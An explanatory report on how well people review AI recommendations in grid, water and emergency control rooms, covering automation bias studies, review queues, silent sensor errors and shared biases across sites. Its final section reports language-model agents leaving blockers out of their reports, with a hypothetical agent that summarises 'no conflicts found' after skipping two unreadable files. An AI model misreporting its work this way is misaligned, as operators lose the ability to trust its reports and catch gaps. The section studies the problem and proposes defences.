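If a share *p* of the AI's recommendations is wrong, and reviewers reject a share *c* of the wrong recommendations and a share *r* of the correct ones, then *p*(1 − *c*) of all recommendations are errors that get through and (1 − *p*)*r* are correct ones that reviewers reject. For example, if 40 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, 40(1 − *c*) errors get through and reviewers reject 960*r* correct recommendations.

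| | Wrong recommendations carried out | Correct recommendations refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 40 | 0 |
| Good reviewer (c = 90%, r = 5%) | 4 | 48 |
| Poor reviewer (c = 35%, r = 25%) | 26 | 240 |

The good reviewer is hypothetical, but the poor reviewer's rates come from experiments. Students using a cockpit aid caught about 35% of its wrong instructions, and air traffic controllers rejected 25% of solutions that were in fact their own. The two rates come from different people doing different tasks, so one operator would not necessarily have both.

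Whether review is worth having depends on what each mistake costs. If a wrong action does harm H and refusing a correct one loses L, review pays when

p · c · H > (1 − p) · r · L

H has to be only 1.3 times L with the good reviewer, but 17 times L with the poor one. Opening a breaker in error and blacking out a district probably meets that condition, but a slightly wrong voltage setpoint may not. The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. If only 4 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, the required ratios rise to about 14 and 178, because the reviewer has fewer errors to stop and just as many chances to refuse something useful. The formula leaves out the delay that review causes. It also treats all errors as equally harmful, so an owner should repeat the calculation separately for the worst ones.

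### Planting known errors

The practical way to measure how often operators catch wrong advice is to plant errors in a training simulator, where testers know the correct response in advance and mistakes can't disrupt anyone's water or electricity. Operating logs aren't enough because they show which recommendations an operator accepted, but a wrong recommendation that did no visible harm looks the same as a right one.

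The test replays recorded shifts to operators and shows the AI's recommendations on their usual screen. Testers replace some of the recommendations with wrong ones based on faults that really happen, such as a sensor stuck at yesterday's value or a grid model that treats an open breaker as closed. They should leave evidence of each fault where an operator would normally find it, because if no available reading could expose the error, the test measures the instruments rather than the operator. A rejection counts as a catch only if it comes early enough to prevent the harm. The test must also include correct recommendations to measure how often operators reject those.

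The operator should also be as busy as on a real shift, with phone calls, alarms and paperwork, because a catch rate measured on a quiet afternoon is a poor guide to performance during a storm. Running the same scenarios with thirty seconds, two minutes and ten minutes for each decision shows how much the catch rate falls under time pressure.

Some scenarios should include a problem that the AI doesn't mention, because *c* and *r* cover only the recommendations it makes. Other operators should work through the same scenarios without the AI. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish error detection from synergy, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. The catch rate measures error detection, but judging synergy also requires the refusal rate and a comparison with people and AI working separately.

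A test with few planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how often operators catch them. If they catch 18 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 68% to 99%. Catching 90 out of 100 narrows it to between 82% and 95%. The errors also have to be rare, or operators learn to expect them and check harder than they would at work. If 1% of the 144 voltage setpoints that an AI might propose in a shift are wrong, collecting 100 errors takes about 69 shifts, and few owners would pay for that much simulator time. Owners can instead pool results from many operators' routine training, or plant errors more often and treat the result as an optimistic estimate.

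### When the advice is wrong or missing

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation, or to do nothing when it gives none, despite other available evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the standard experiment on it in 1999, and it is close to the test just described. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the same results in more detail.

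Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

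| | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed events, of the six on which the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | None given |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid did better overall, so an owner who looked only at the total would have approved the aid. It prevented many ordinary lapses but introduced errors that students without it almost never made. On a power grid, a few such errors could easily do more harm than the lapses it prevented.

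The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, which they put at about 82% when the true figure was 94%, so too much faith in the aid doesn't explain the result well. Students who felt the aid took over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

Aviation Today (2000) reported a similar result with professional pilots. In a simulated flight, a warning system falsely announced an engine fire, and virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

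It is hard to know how far these rates apply to grid or water operators. Training and experience should help, though the pilots had both. No owner should install an aid that goes wrong on 12 events in 100, but a more reliable one would give people less practice in doubting it.

Sometimes automation stops altogether and people have to do the task by hand. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. It used Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to +1. More automation correlated with better routine performance (+0.51) and worse performance after a breakdown (−0.34). In experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that chooses an action, the figures were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

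This is a problem for advisory mode, because an AI that recommends an action is already past that boundary. It suggests that an owner worried about breakdowns should consider an AI that presents its analysis and leaves the choice of action to the operator. But there is little evidence that the boundary is sharp. The −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, and the method ranked results without measuring how large the differences were. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

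### When the advice is right

People also reject good advice. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, recorded how 16 air traffic controllers in Ireland resolved simulated conflicts between aircraft. Two weeks later, the controllers worked with an aid that they believed was automated but that replayed human solutions to the same conflicts. The map was rotated and the place names were changed so that the controllers would not recognise them. Half of the proposals were the controller's own earlier solutions, and the rest were a colleague's different but safe solutions.

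The controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They had 15 seconds for each decision and took about five on average. Every proposal would have worked, so the refusal rates for correct advice were 25% and 43%. A refusal did little damage in this experiment because the controller could choose another solution. It would do more damage in a control room where working out an alternative takes ten minutes and the line trips in eight.

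Controllers may reject their own solutions because they solve the same conflict differently from day to day. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn gave 14 Swedish controllers the same conflict four times. All of them solved it consistently at least three times, by at least one of several definitions of consistency, so inconsistency may explain some of the refusals but probably not all. Five of the controllers also received advice labelled as coming from either a colleague or a machine. In a questionnaire they leaned towards the human source, but the label made little difference to what they accepted.

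Workload had as large an effect as the source of the solution. The Irish controllers accepted 74.6% of proposals in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Busy controllers may have welcomed the help, or they may have checked less. The experiment can't separate these explanations because none of the proposals were wrong and the 15-second limit never changed. Westin also combined proposals made in approval mode and veto mode in the analysis, so the results don't show which mode led to more careful review.

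The most relevant evidence for emergency services is a randomised trial in Copenhagen, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021). The trial tested a model that analyses live emergency call audio and estimates every second whether the patient's heart has stopped. When the model detected a likely arrest, the trial randomly determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Dispatchers who saw one could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle.

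Across all the calls it processed, the model recognised 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. But among the 654 confirmed arrests in the trial, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also recognised arrests no faster with the alert.

By the simple definition, the dispatchers' refusal rate was low. They failed to recognise 22 of the 318 arrests for which they saw an alert, or 7%. But they would have recognised most of these arrests without an alert. At the rate of the group without alerts, they would have missed about 30, and only in those cases could the alerts have made a difference. The alerts perhaps helped in eight of them and failed in the other 22. An owner should calculate the refusal rate separately for cases that operators get wrong on their own, because otherwise a tool that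 changes almost nothing can look well accepted.

The dispatchers had reason to be sceptical, since about 82% of the alerts were false. But Blomberg and colleagues calculated that obeying every alert would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by only 2.7%. It would have led to 54 more recognised arrests and 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest recognised. Many services would accept that trade on a normal day, but perhaps not when no ambulance is free.

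### Operators who like the tool

TenneT's GridOptions is one of the few AI advisers in grid control rooms that researchers have evaluated with their users. When next-day forecasts show an overloaded line, the tool searches for ways to reroute power by reconnecting lines at substations. Rerouting costs far less than paying power plants to change their output. Operators choose from the plans the tool proposes, and *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* notes that advice goes only from the tool to the operator.

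*User experience evaluation of an AI-based decision-support tool* reports a study in which the operators did tasks designed around GridOptions and filled in standard questionnaires on usability and workload. Everyone who used the tool took part, and it scored highly on almost every measure. That is a good sign for adoption, and operators who dislike a tool are unlikely to review its advice carefully. But the students in the flight simulator also performed well with their aid when it was right, so high user scores can't replace a test of whether operators catch planted errors.

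Operators planning for the next day have hours to check advice, so time is a smaller problem than in real-time operation. Missing options are harder to deal with. On real data from TenneT's grid, an exhaustive search found useful plans that had been missed by an evolutionary search, which improves a set of candidate plans over many rounds. An operator reviewing a shortlist can reject bad plans but can't tell whether a better one was left out.

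### Reviewing AI agents

Language-model agents give reviewers far more to read. An agent handling a grid outage might query a database, draft and revise a switching plan, and write to a field crew, asking for permission several times. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people who face repeated requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Agents also produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can check them, and the explanations do not always reflect what drove the agent's actions. Their position paper draws on other research and reports no catch rate of its own.

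*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of people attempting a simpler version of the job. Psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check a language model's grades for 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about learning where the AI tended to make mistakes and looking there. The study recorded participants' opinions of these approaches but did not compare how many errors participants caught with each.

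A reviewer needs only the answer and a model solution to check a grade. To check an agent's switching plan, the reviewer must also know the current state of the grid and what the field crew is doing, so 15 seconds would be even less adequate.

### When requests arrive together

A reviewer who is accurate on each case can still fail by falling behind. Suppose one person reviews requests in the order they arrive and takes two minutes on average, so they can handle at most 30 an hour. If requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour and the reviewer can handle μ an hour, the reviewer is busy for a fraction ρ = λ/μ of the time.

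The standard model of such a queue assumes that review times also vary randomly. In this model, the system is ρ times as likely to hold n + 1 requests as n. A new request therefore finds an average of ρ/(1 − ρ) requests ahead of it, including the one under review, and each takes two minutes on average.

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average number ahead | Average wait before review starts |
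| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 67% | 2 | 4 minutes |
| 28 | 93% | 14 | 28 minutes |
| More than 30 | All of it | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Increasing requests from 20 to 28 an hour adds 40% to the work but makes the wait seven times as long. At 40 an hour, the queue grows by ten every hour, so a request that arrives after three hours waits about an hour. If every review took exactly two minutes, waits would be half as long at 20 and 28 requests an hour, but the queue would still grow at any rate above 30.

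In approval mode, these delays hold back correct commands. In veto mode, commands go out unread if the reviewer doesn't get to them before the time limit. At 40 requests an hour, this happens to at least a quarter of them.

The model assumes that requests arrive independently, which is least true in an emergency. If one line failure produces 30 recommendations at once, the last waits 58 minutes, even if the shift averages only five an hour. If all 30 have to take effect within 20 minutes, the reviewer can finish ten at most.

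Control rooms already have this problem with alarms. Engineers call it an alarm flood when alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them, and a common threshold is ten in ten minutes. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, operators received 275 alarms in about eleven minutes. An AI that asks for approval during an alarm flood competes with the alarms for the operator's attention, and it would probably make the most requests at those times.

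A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested remote human approval across a whole fleet of driverless cars at once. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for an answer. The cut put out traffic lights in nearly a third of the city, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

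According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the state regulator, lights began to fail around noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above usual and answers slowed down. Some cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. That total overstates the effect of the backlog because some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

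The cars operated in approval mode, and a car stayed where it was if nobody answered its request. Standing still is usually safe for one car on an empty street, but bad for many cars in a gridlocked city. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), the company said stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". The surge in requests also delayed answers on the hotline for first responders, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

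The order of the queue mattered too. According to a Stanford CIS commentary, some robotaxis blocked others, so freeing one car could depend on freeing another first. Switching actions on a power grid can also depend on each other, so a reviewer who takes them in order of arrival may approve one that cannot go ahead yet.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The queue arithmetic supports this view. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Demand for reviewers grew with the fleet and the size of the power cut, and that evening it exceeded the supply.

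Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests and can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. The alert is clearly an improvement, but asking for confirmation less often means that cars make more decisions without a person. That is sensible if remote workers almost always said yes and riskier if they often stopped a car from making a mistake. Waymo's accounts do not include how often the workers said no, which would settle the question.

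### Ways to improve review

**Training on the errors themselves.** In a second experiment with the same simulator, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students. Before the test, one group learned that people tend to follow wrong instructions and to miss events when the aid is silent, and how to avoid both errors. They followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, against 3.84 for students with ordinary training, so the catch rate rose from 36% to 57%. Telling students that they must verify every instruction worked less well, and adding the word "Verify" to each message had no measurable effect. The training adds no time per case unless people then check more slowly, but it did not reduce the number of events that students missed when the aid was silent. Because the students flew the test right after the lesson, an owner would have to test again after a few months to see whether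 the improvement lasts.

Skitka also compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students who worked alone, and the pairs caught no more errors. This was a weak form of second review, because the second student looked at the same display and also had to solve multiplication problems. Two people who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their mistakes were independent, but they rarely are when both people read the same screen. Letting either person reject a recommendation also increases rejections, for example from 10% with one person to 19% with two.

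The effect of a second reviewer on delays depends on how the two divide the work. At 28 requests an hour, two reviewers who share one queue and each take the next case reduce the average wait before review from 28 minutes to about half a minute. If both must review every request in turn, the average time from request to approval doubles from 30 minutes to an hour. Requiring both approvals therefore suits rare commands with severe consequences, while sharing the queue suits periods with many requests, such as storms.

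**Judging before seeing the advice.** People are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own, according to the research that Mitchell and colleagues review. Hiding the recommendation until the operator has written down a decision should reduce this effect, though the research supports the existence of the effect more than it supports this remedy. Hiding the recommendation also slows review. If an independent diagnosis takes five minutes instead of two, one reviewer can handle 12 cases an hour instead of 30.

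Hiding the recommendation in a random tenth of cases would take much less time. The average case then takes 2.3 minutes, and the reviewer can still handle 26 an hour. The cases with hidden recommendations also show how often operators would have reached the same answer alone, which the Copenhagen trial needed a control group to measure. In an emergency, the software should show everything at once.

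Cutting the reviewer's load from 28 requests an hour to 20 reduces the average wait from 28 minutes to four and leaves more attention for each case. This works only if the remaining requests include most of the wrong advice. If a share *s* of all errors reaches the reviewer, who catches a share *c* of those, review stops *s* · *c* of all errors. Suppose a reviewer who sees every request catches 50% of the errors. If only 80% of the errors reach the reviewer after the cut, the reviewer has to catch more than 62.5% of those for review to stop more errors than before.

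The owner should select recommendations for human review if they call for a large change, are hard to reverse, or disagree with an independent measurement. Fixed rules can check all of these in well under a second. These criteria are better than the AI's own confidence, because an AI that relies on a stuck sensor will have high confidence in wrong recommendations. The owner should still send a small random sample of the unselected recommendations to a reviewer with no backlog, such as an engineer the next morning, to find errors that the selection rules missed.

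## Finding small errors that stay hidden and add up

Some real errors leave no evidence for an attentive operator to find, unlike the errors testers plant in a simulator. A silent error is a wrong value or action that triggers no alarm and looks normal to the people watching, so they can approve it even after careful, unhurried review. A single small silent error rarely does much harm, but it becomes dangerous if it lasts for months or occurs at hundreds of sites at once.

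### Where silent errors come from

Many small errors begin with a sensor. It may be biased, reading too high or too low by a constant amount, or it may freeze and keep sending its last value. A frozen value is hard to spot if the true value normally changes little.

Drift is slower. A film builds up on a probe, pipes age, or customers install solar panels, and a model that was accurate two years ago gradually becomes less so. Statistical tests can detect some drift, but only if there is an accurate reference to compare against.

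An AI can also cause damage while doing exactly what its designers asked, if they left a harmful side effect out of its objective (the quantity it tries to minimise or maximise). Suppose an AI keeps the voltage near its target by moving a transformer's tap changer, a mechanical switch that wears slightly with every move. If the objective counts voltage errors but not wear, the AI may move the switch 40 times a day where operators moved it 10 times. The voltage chart would improve while the switch took only five years to wear as much as it would in twenty at the operators' rate.

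Safety margins can shrink in a similar way. If an AI recommends 2% less reserve generation each month than the month before, each change looks trivial, but after two years the reserve has shrunk by 38%. A reviewer who compares each proposal with last month's figure will probably never object. If the reviewer used the original figure instead, they would see a loss of 11% after six months.

### How a controller hides a faulty sensor

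Suppose the chlorine analyser at a water plant starts to read 0.2 milligrams per litre too high. The controller has a setpoint of 1.0 and adjusts the dosing pump until the reading matches it. If *b* is the bias and *s* the setpoint, then

reading = true level + b = s, so true level = s − b

The true level is therefore 0.8, while the trend chart shows a flat line at 1.0. Without the controller, the dose would have stayed the same, the reading would have risen to 1.2, and someone might have asked why. The controller hides that rise by lowering the dose, an effect engineers call masking.

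A growing bias is worse. If a film adds 0.01 milligrams per litre to the analyser's reading each day, then after 80 days the true chlorine level has fallen to 0.2, the lowest the US rule allows for water entering the pipes. The chart stays flat throughout, and a low-chlorine alarm that uses the same analyser doesn't go off.

The error now shows in the pump's dose instead of the reading. If the water uses up 1.5 milligrams per litre on its own, the pump has to add 2.5 to leave 1.0. With the bias of 0.2, it adds only 2.3, or 8% less. An operator could notice the drop, but a change in the river can have the same effect. Testing a sample by hand is more reliable, and a weekly test with a kit accurate to about 0.1 would probably reveal the growing film in the second or third week.

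An AI makes the problem harder if engineers train and grade it on the plant's own records. They are then treating the biased readings as the truth, so the AI scores well as long as it agrees with the faulty analyser.

### Why some readings always pass the consistency check

Grid control rooms partly guard against bad readings with state estimation. A program estimates the voltages and flows that best fit all the readings, usually by minimising the sum of the squared gaps between the readings and the fitted values. It then flags any reading far from the fit.

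Take a substation where the power arriving on line A leaves on lines B and C, so that A = B + C. The true flows are 100, 60 and 40 megawatts, but A's meter reads 110. The other meters are accurate, and the program gives every reading equal weight.

| Readings available | Best fit for A, B and C | Gap between reading and fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 110, 60, 50 | None |
| A, B and C | 106.7, 63.3, 43.3 | 3.3 at every meter |
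| A, an accurate second meter on A, B and C | 104, 62, 42 | 6 at the faulty meter, 4 at the second meter, 2 at B and C |
| A, a copy of A's faulty signal, B and C | 108, 64, 44 | 2 at both A readings, 4 at B and C |

With only A and B, the program has to accept both and calculate C from them. The fit is perfect, but C is wrong by 10 megawatts. The same thing happens in a network of any size when removing a reading would leave some part of the network undetermined. The program can always set that part to match the reading exactly, so the gap is zero and the reading passes the check, however large its error.

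One extra reading shows that a meter is wrong, but not which one. Adding a second, separate meter on A is enough to identify it. The last row is the most troubling case because a copied signal looks like a second meter and outweighs the accurate readings, so the program finds the largest gaps at the two meters that are right.

### Europe, 9 to 11 January 2019

ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019) describes how outdated measurements helped keep Germany's grid out of balance for almost two days. Grid companies use an automatic controller that compares the power crossing their borders with the scheduled amount and signals power plants to raise or lower their output to close the gap. At 13:25 on 9 January, a communication line failed between two substations on the German-Austrian border. TenneT's German controller kept using the last values it had received for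 four cross-border lines, which showed a total export of 723 megawatts.

German wind farms were producing 34 gigawatts at the time. Their output later fell as low as 4 gigawatts, and the four lines went from exporting power to importing up to 330 megawatts. The controller still counted 723 megawatts of exports, so its error reached about 1,000 megawatts. It calculated a surplus that did not exist and ordered plants to produce less. This caused a real shortage, but TenneT's screens showed the system in balance, just as the chart at the water plant showed 1.0.

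Coordinators at Amprion, another German grid company, noticed the low frequency at 10:00 the next day, more than 20 hours after the fault. With colleagues in Switzerland, they added up the imbalances that all the companies were reporting. The total was a surplus, which was inconsistent with a low frequency, so they knew some company's data were wrong but didn't know whose.

TenneT's staff checked twice that day and found no error. At 17:00 they looked at the controller's inputs. The controller had two values for each line, as it should, but they matched because the equipment had made both from one signal. At 23:00 the staff phoned the neighbouring companies and compared line flows, which also matched because the figures came from different meters than the ones the controller used. TenneT's own state estimation had the correct flows throughout.

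The European grid's frequency swings briefly at the change of the hour, when many plants change their output to match hourly contracts. At 21:02, between these two checks, a large swing added to the hidden shortage, and the frequency fell to 49.808 hertz, the largest deviation since 2006. An automatic scheme in France disconnected 1,700 megawatts of industrial demand. Almost all of Europe's fastest reserves were already in use, so another large failure then could have cut off more customers. TenneT found the fault at 09:37 on 11 January, 44 hours after it began, by comparing the controller's inputs with the line flows.

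Eurelectric (2019), which represents the electricity industry, objected that the main recommendation dealt with the hourly swings even though the frozen measurements were the actual cause. The objection seems fair, because hourly swings happen every day and the frozen values made this one exceptional. The hourly swing was still the larger part of the shortfall. At 21:02 the frequency was 192 millihertz low, and ENTSO-E attributes about 60 millihertz of this to the long-lasting deviation. By ENTSO-E's rule of thumb, an error of 1,000 megawatts explains only about 40 of those 60.

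The remedies in ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* (2021) are mostly simple rules. An alarm sounds if a cross-border reading hardly changes for a minute or so. The first and second values must come from different sources over different communication paths. Software checks that the flows at each border substation add up to zero, and compares the controller's inputs with the state estimate. None of these rules requires a learned model, and comparing the inputs with the state estimate would have been enough to expose the 2019 fault.

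### Florida, 11 January 2019

Seven minutes after TenneT corrected its controller, an unrelated fault in Florida set off oscillations in the grid of eastern North America. NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019) traces the fault to a loose connection in a cabinet at one power plant.

A steam turbine can spin dangerously fast if its generator suddenly loses its load. To prevent this, a control compares the steam going in with the electrical power coming out, and shuts the steam valves if they differ by more than 20%. The control calculated the electrical power from a voltage measurement carried by the loose connection. When the connection failed, the calculated power was far too low, so the control shut the valves. Steam and power both dropped towards zero, the difference disappeared, and the valves reopened. This cycle repeated about every four seconds.

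The Florida plant's output swung by around 200 megawatts every four seconds. That is close to a natural rhythm of the eastern grid, so the swings spread, reaching about 50 megawatts in New England. Regional coordinators saw them but did not confirm the source until hours after they had stopped, partly because their shared hotline was out of order. Some companies took plants off automatic control, but this had no effect. The swings ended after 18 minutes, when the plant's superintendent shut the turbine down.

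The plant's control system measured output with three devices and required two of the measurements to match. This safeguard failed because all three devices took their voltage from the same failed connection and gave the same wrong value. The protection relays had a separate voltage measurement that stayed correct, but the turbine control did not use it.

The swings were obvious, but the fault behind them had shown few signs for five months. From August 2018, the plant's output had shown odd spikes every few weeks, rare enough that each could be dismissed as a brief loss of signal. Only someone who kept count of them would have had a reason to open the cabinet.

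A reviewer who tests only the AI would miss faults like these. *Organising AI for safety* (Gazos, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) applies theories of industrial accidents to AI controllers in microgrids, small local grids that can disconnect from the main one. It argues that guidelines for trustworthy AI focus on AI in isolation, while new weaknesses can arise from how the AI interacts with other components. One warning sign is a component that serves several functions, as the voltage signal did in Florida. The analysis draws on published designs rather than incidents because AI in microgrids is still mostly at the research stage.

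### Adding up across sites

Suppose 400 sites use the same AI to control their batteries, and each site's output differs from its plan by a random error of about 0.5 megawatts. Some sites are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent, their typical total grows with the square root of the number of sites, so it is about 0.5 × √400, or 10 megawatts. Now suppose every site also has a bias of 0.1 megawatts in the same direction, perhaps because engineers trained the model on mild winters. These biases don't cancel, so they add up to 0.1 × 400, or 40 megawatts.

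Across *n* sites, independent errors of typical size σ add up to a typical total of σ√*n*, while a shared bias *b* adds up to *nb*. The two totals are equal when *n* = (σ/*b*)², which is 25 sites in this example.

| Sites | Total from independent errors of 0.5 MW | Total from a shared bias of 0.1 MW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 MW | 0.1 MW |
| 25 | 2.5 MW | 2.5 MW |
| 400 | 10 MW | 40 MW |
| 10,000 | 50 MW | 1,000 MW |

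A successful trial at one site is therefore weak evidence about how the fleet will perform. The bias at one site is a fifth of the random error, so it takes roughly 100 independent readings to detect it by averaging. Across 400 sites, a single reading of the total could be enough, because the bias adds up to 40 megawatts while the random error is typically 10. The best place to look for a shared bias is a total that someone measures independently, such as the flow through the transformer that supplies the whole area.

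Real errors are rarely independent, since neighbouring sites share the same weather. If the errors at any two sites have a correlation ρ, the typical total becomes

σ · √(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With a correlation of only 0.05 between sites, the random part of the total error for 400 sites rises from 10 to about 46 megawatts. A bias of 40 megawatts no longer stands out in one reading, so the owner has to average the total over many days to find it.

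A harmful bias can be tiny on each device. If a model running on 13 million of Itron's connected devices were wrong by one watt on each device, all in the same direction, the total error would be 13 megawatts. Using models from several vendors reduces this risk, but the reduction is smaller than it seems if the models all rely on the same weather forecast.

### Adding up over time

Some oven and radio clocks keep time by counting the cycles of mains electricity, which in Europe number 50 a second. From mid-January to early March 2018 the frequency averaged about 49.996 hertz, according to ENTSO-E's *Continuing frequency deviation in the Continental European Power System* (2018). At that frequency a clock loses 0.004/50 of a second every second, or about 7 seconds a day. After 50 days, many European clocks were nearly six minutes slow. The missing energy came to 113 gigawatt-hours, an average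 of only about 94 megawatts on a grid that serves 25 countries.

The area that includes Serbia and Kosovo was putting too little energy into the grid because of a political dispute. This cause was known, and the open question was who would make up the missing energy, but a hidden bias would have added up in the same way. A gap of 4 millihertz is hard to see on a frequency meter because the hourly swings can be dozens of times larger. The swings mostly cancel out, but the gap always has the same sign, so the clocks fall further behind each day. Grid companies reversed the error by keeping the average frequency at 50.01 hertz over March, according to ENTSO-E's *Frequency deviations Continental European TSOs have restored the situation to normal* (2018). This gains about 17 seconds a day, enough to recover six minutes in three weeks.

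Since the frozen readings of 2019, Europe's grid companies have agreed on an alarm to catch silent errors, triggered when clock time shifts by six seconds within four hours. At the 2019 event's average frequency deviation of 30 millihertz, a six-second shift takes just under three hours. In the event itself, the alarm would have taken longer to go off, because the error began at zero and grew as the wind dropped, but it probably would not have taken 20 hours.

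Other owners can keep running totals too. A water plant can compare its chlorine use per million litres this month with the figure for the same month last year. An 8% drop would be easier to see this way than on a daily chart.

### Errors that cause more errors

The errors described so far add up without affecting each other, but in London in 1992, wrong information about ambulances led to poor decisions that produced more wrong information. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes dispatch software that needed nearly perfect information about each vehicle's location and availability. Radio black spots, overloaded channels and crews who pressed the wrong status button kept it from getting that information.

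This had been tolerable for months because staff used the software with a paper copy of each call, corrected the vehicles' status by hand and overrode poor proposals. On the morning of 26 October, managers removed the paper copies, separated the staff who chose vehicles from those on the radio, and had staff use only the computer's proposals. Nothing relevant in the software had changed, but in AI terms the service had moved from advice towards direct control.

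As calls increased during the day, the software sent several ambulances to one incident or failed to send the closest one. The inquiry thought that frustrated crews may have made the records less accurate by pressing buttons out of order or taking a different vehicle. Unanswered warning messages generated more messages, until they scrolled off the screen. Callers rang again to ask where their ambulance was, and the average time to answer a call peaked at around ten minutes. The service carried fewer emergency patients than on an average day that month. The inquiry concluded that the computer had not failed in a technical sense and "did what it had been designed to do". No coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death.

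A simple equation shows why taking away the corrections mattered so much. Let W be the number of wrong records, *a* the number of new ones each hour from outside causes, *g* the number that each existing one produces per hour, and *q* the share that staff correct per hour:

dW/dt = a + gW − qW

If *q* is larger than *g*, the number of wrong records settles at a/(q − g). With invented values of a = 5, g = 0.2 and q = 0.5, that is about 17, which staff can tolerate. If *q* drops to 0.1, the number keeps growing and passes 60 within eight hours, even though the software is just as accurate as before.

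The service went back to the semi-manual method, and on 4 November the system crashed for a different reason. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in a piece of code. Each time the system sent out a vehicle, this code used a little memory and never released it. Nobody noticed until the memory ran out, shortly after 2 am. The inquiry thought that conventional testing would probably not have found the fault, because the code would use very little memory in a test lasting a day or two.

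No grid has many AI-equipped companies yet, so it is harder to study whether they could together push one into a bad state. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND used a simulated market to study this in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*. Generators choose how much power to produce, and companies that buy for consumers choose how much to take. All of them pay a penalty if the two totals differ. At each step, one company picks a new amount, usually but not always a good one. Companies with AI can pick any amount, while the others can change theirs only slightly.

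Tapia and colleagues ran each case 50 times for 1,000 steps. With one or three AI users of each type, the total benefit climbed towards the best level. From six of each type upwards, more and more runs slid into a much worse state. Occasional bad choices caused the slide. A company limited to small moves makes small mistakes, which the next company can offset, but one that can choose freely sometimes makes a mistake too large for the others to repair. When the simulation limited AI users to small moves as well, the slide disappeared, though the total benefit settled somewhat below the best runs. Letting AI users decide faster or make better choices did not cause a slide either.

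Tapia and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one algorithm, could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on, and did not simulate power lines overloading or failing. "AI" here means little more than a wider choice of actions, so the results don't show how often a real AI would choose badly. They do suggest that an action that is safe for one company can be unsafe when many can take it.

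### What AI agents leave out of their reports

Language-model agents can make errors that go unnoticed in what they report about their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The models' safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception".

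Suppose a grid company asks an agent to check 40 outage reports for conflicts, and two of the files will not open. The agent reads the other 38 and writes "no conflicts found". That may be true of the 38 it read, but an operator can't tell from the summary that two reports were never checked. More careful review doesn't help much, because the operator would have to repeat the agent's work to find the gap. It is better if the software that gives the agent access to the files keeps its own list of which files the agent opened and which failed, prints it above the summary, and prevents the agent from editing it.

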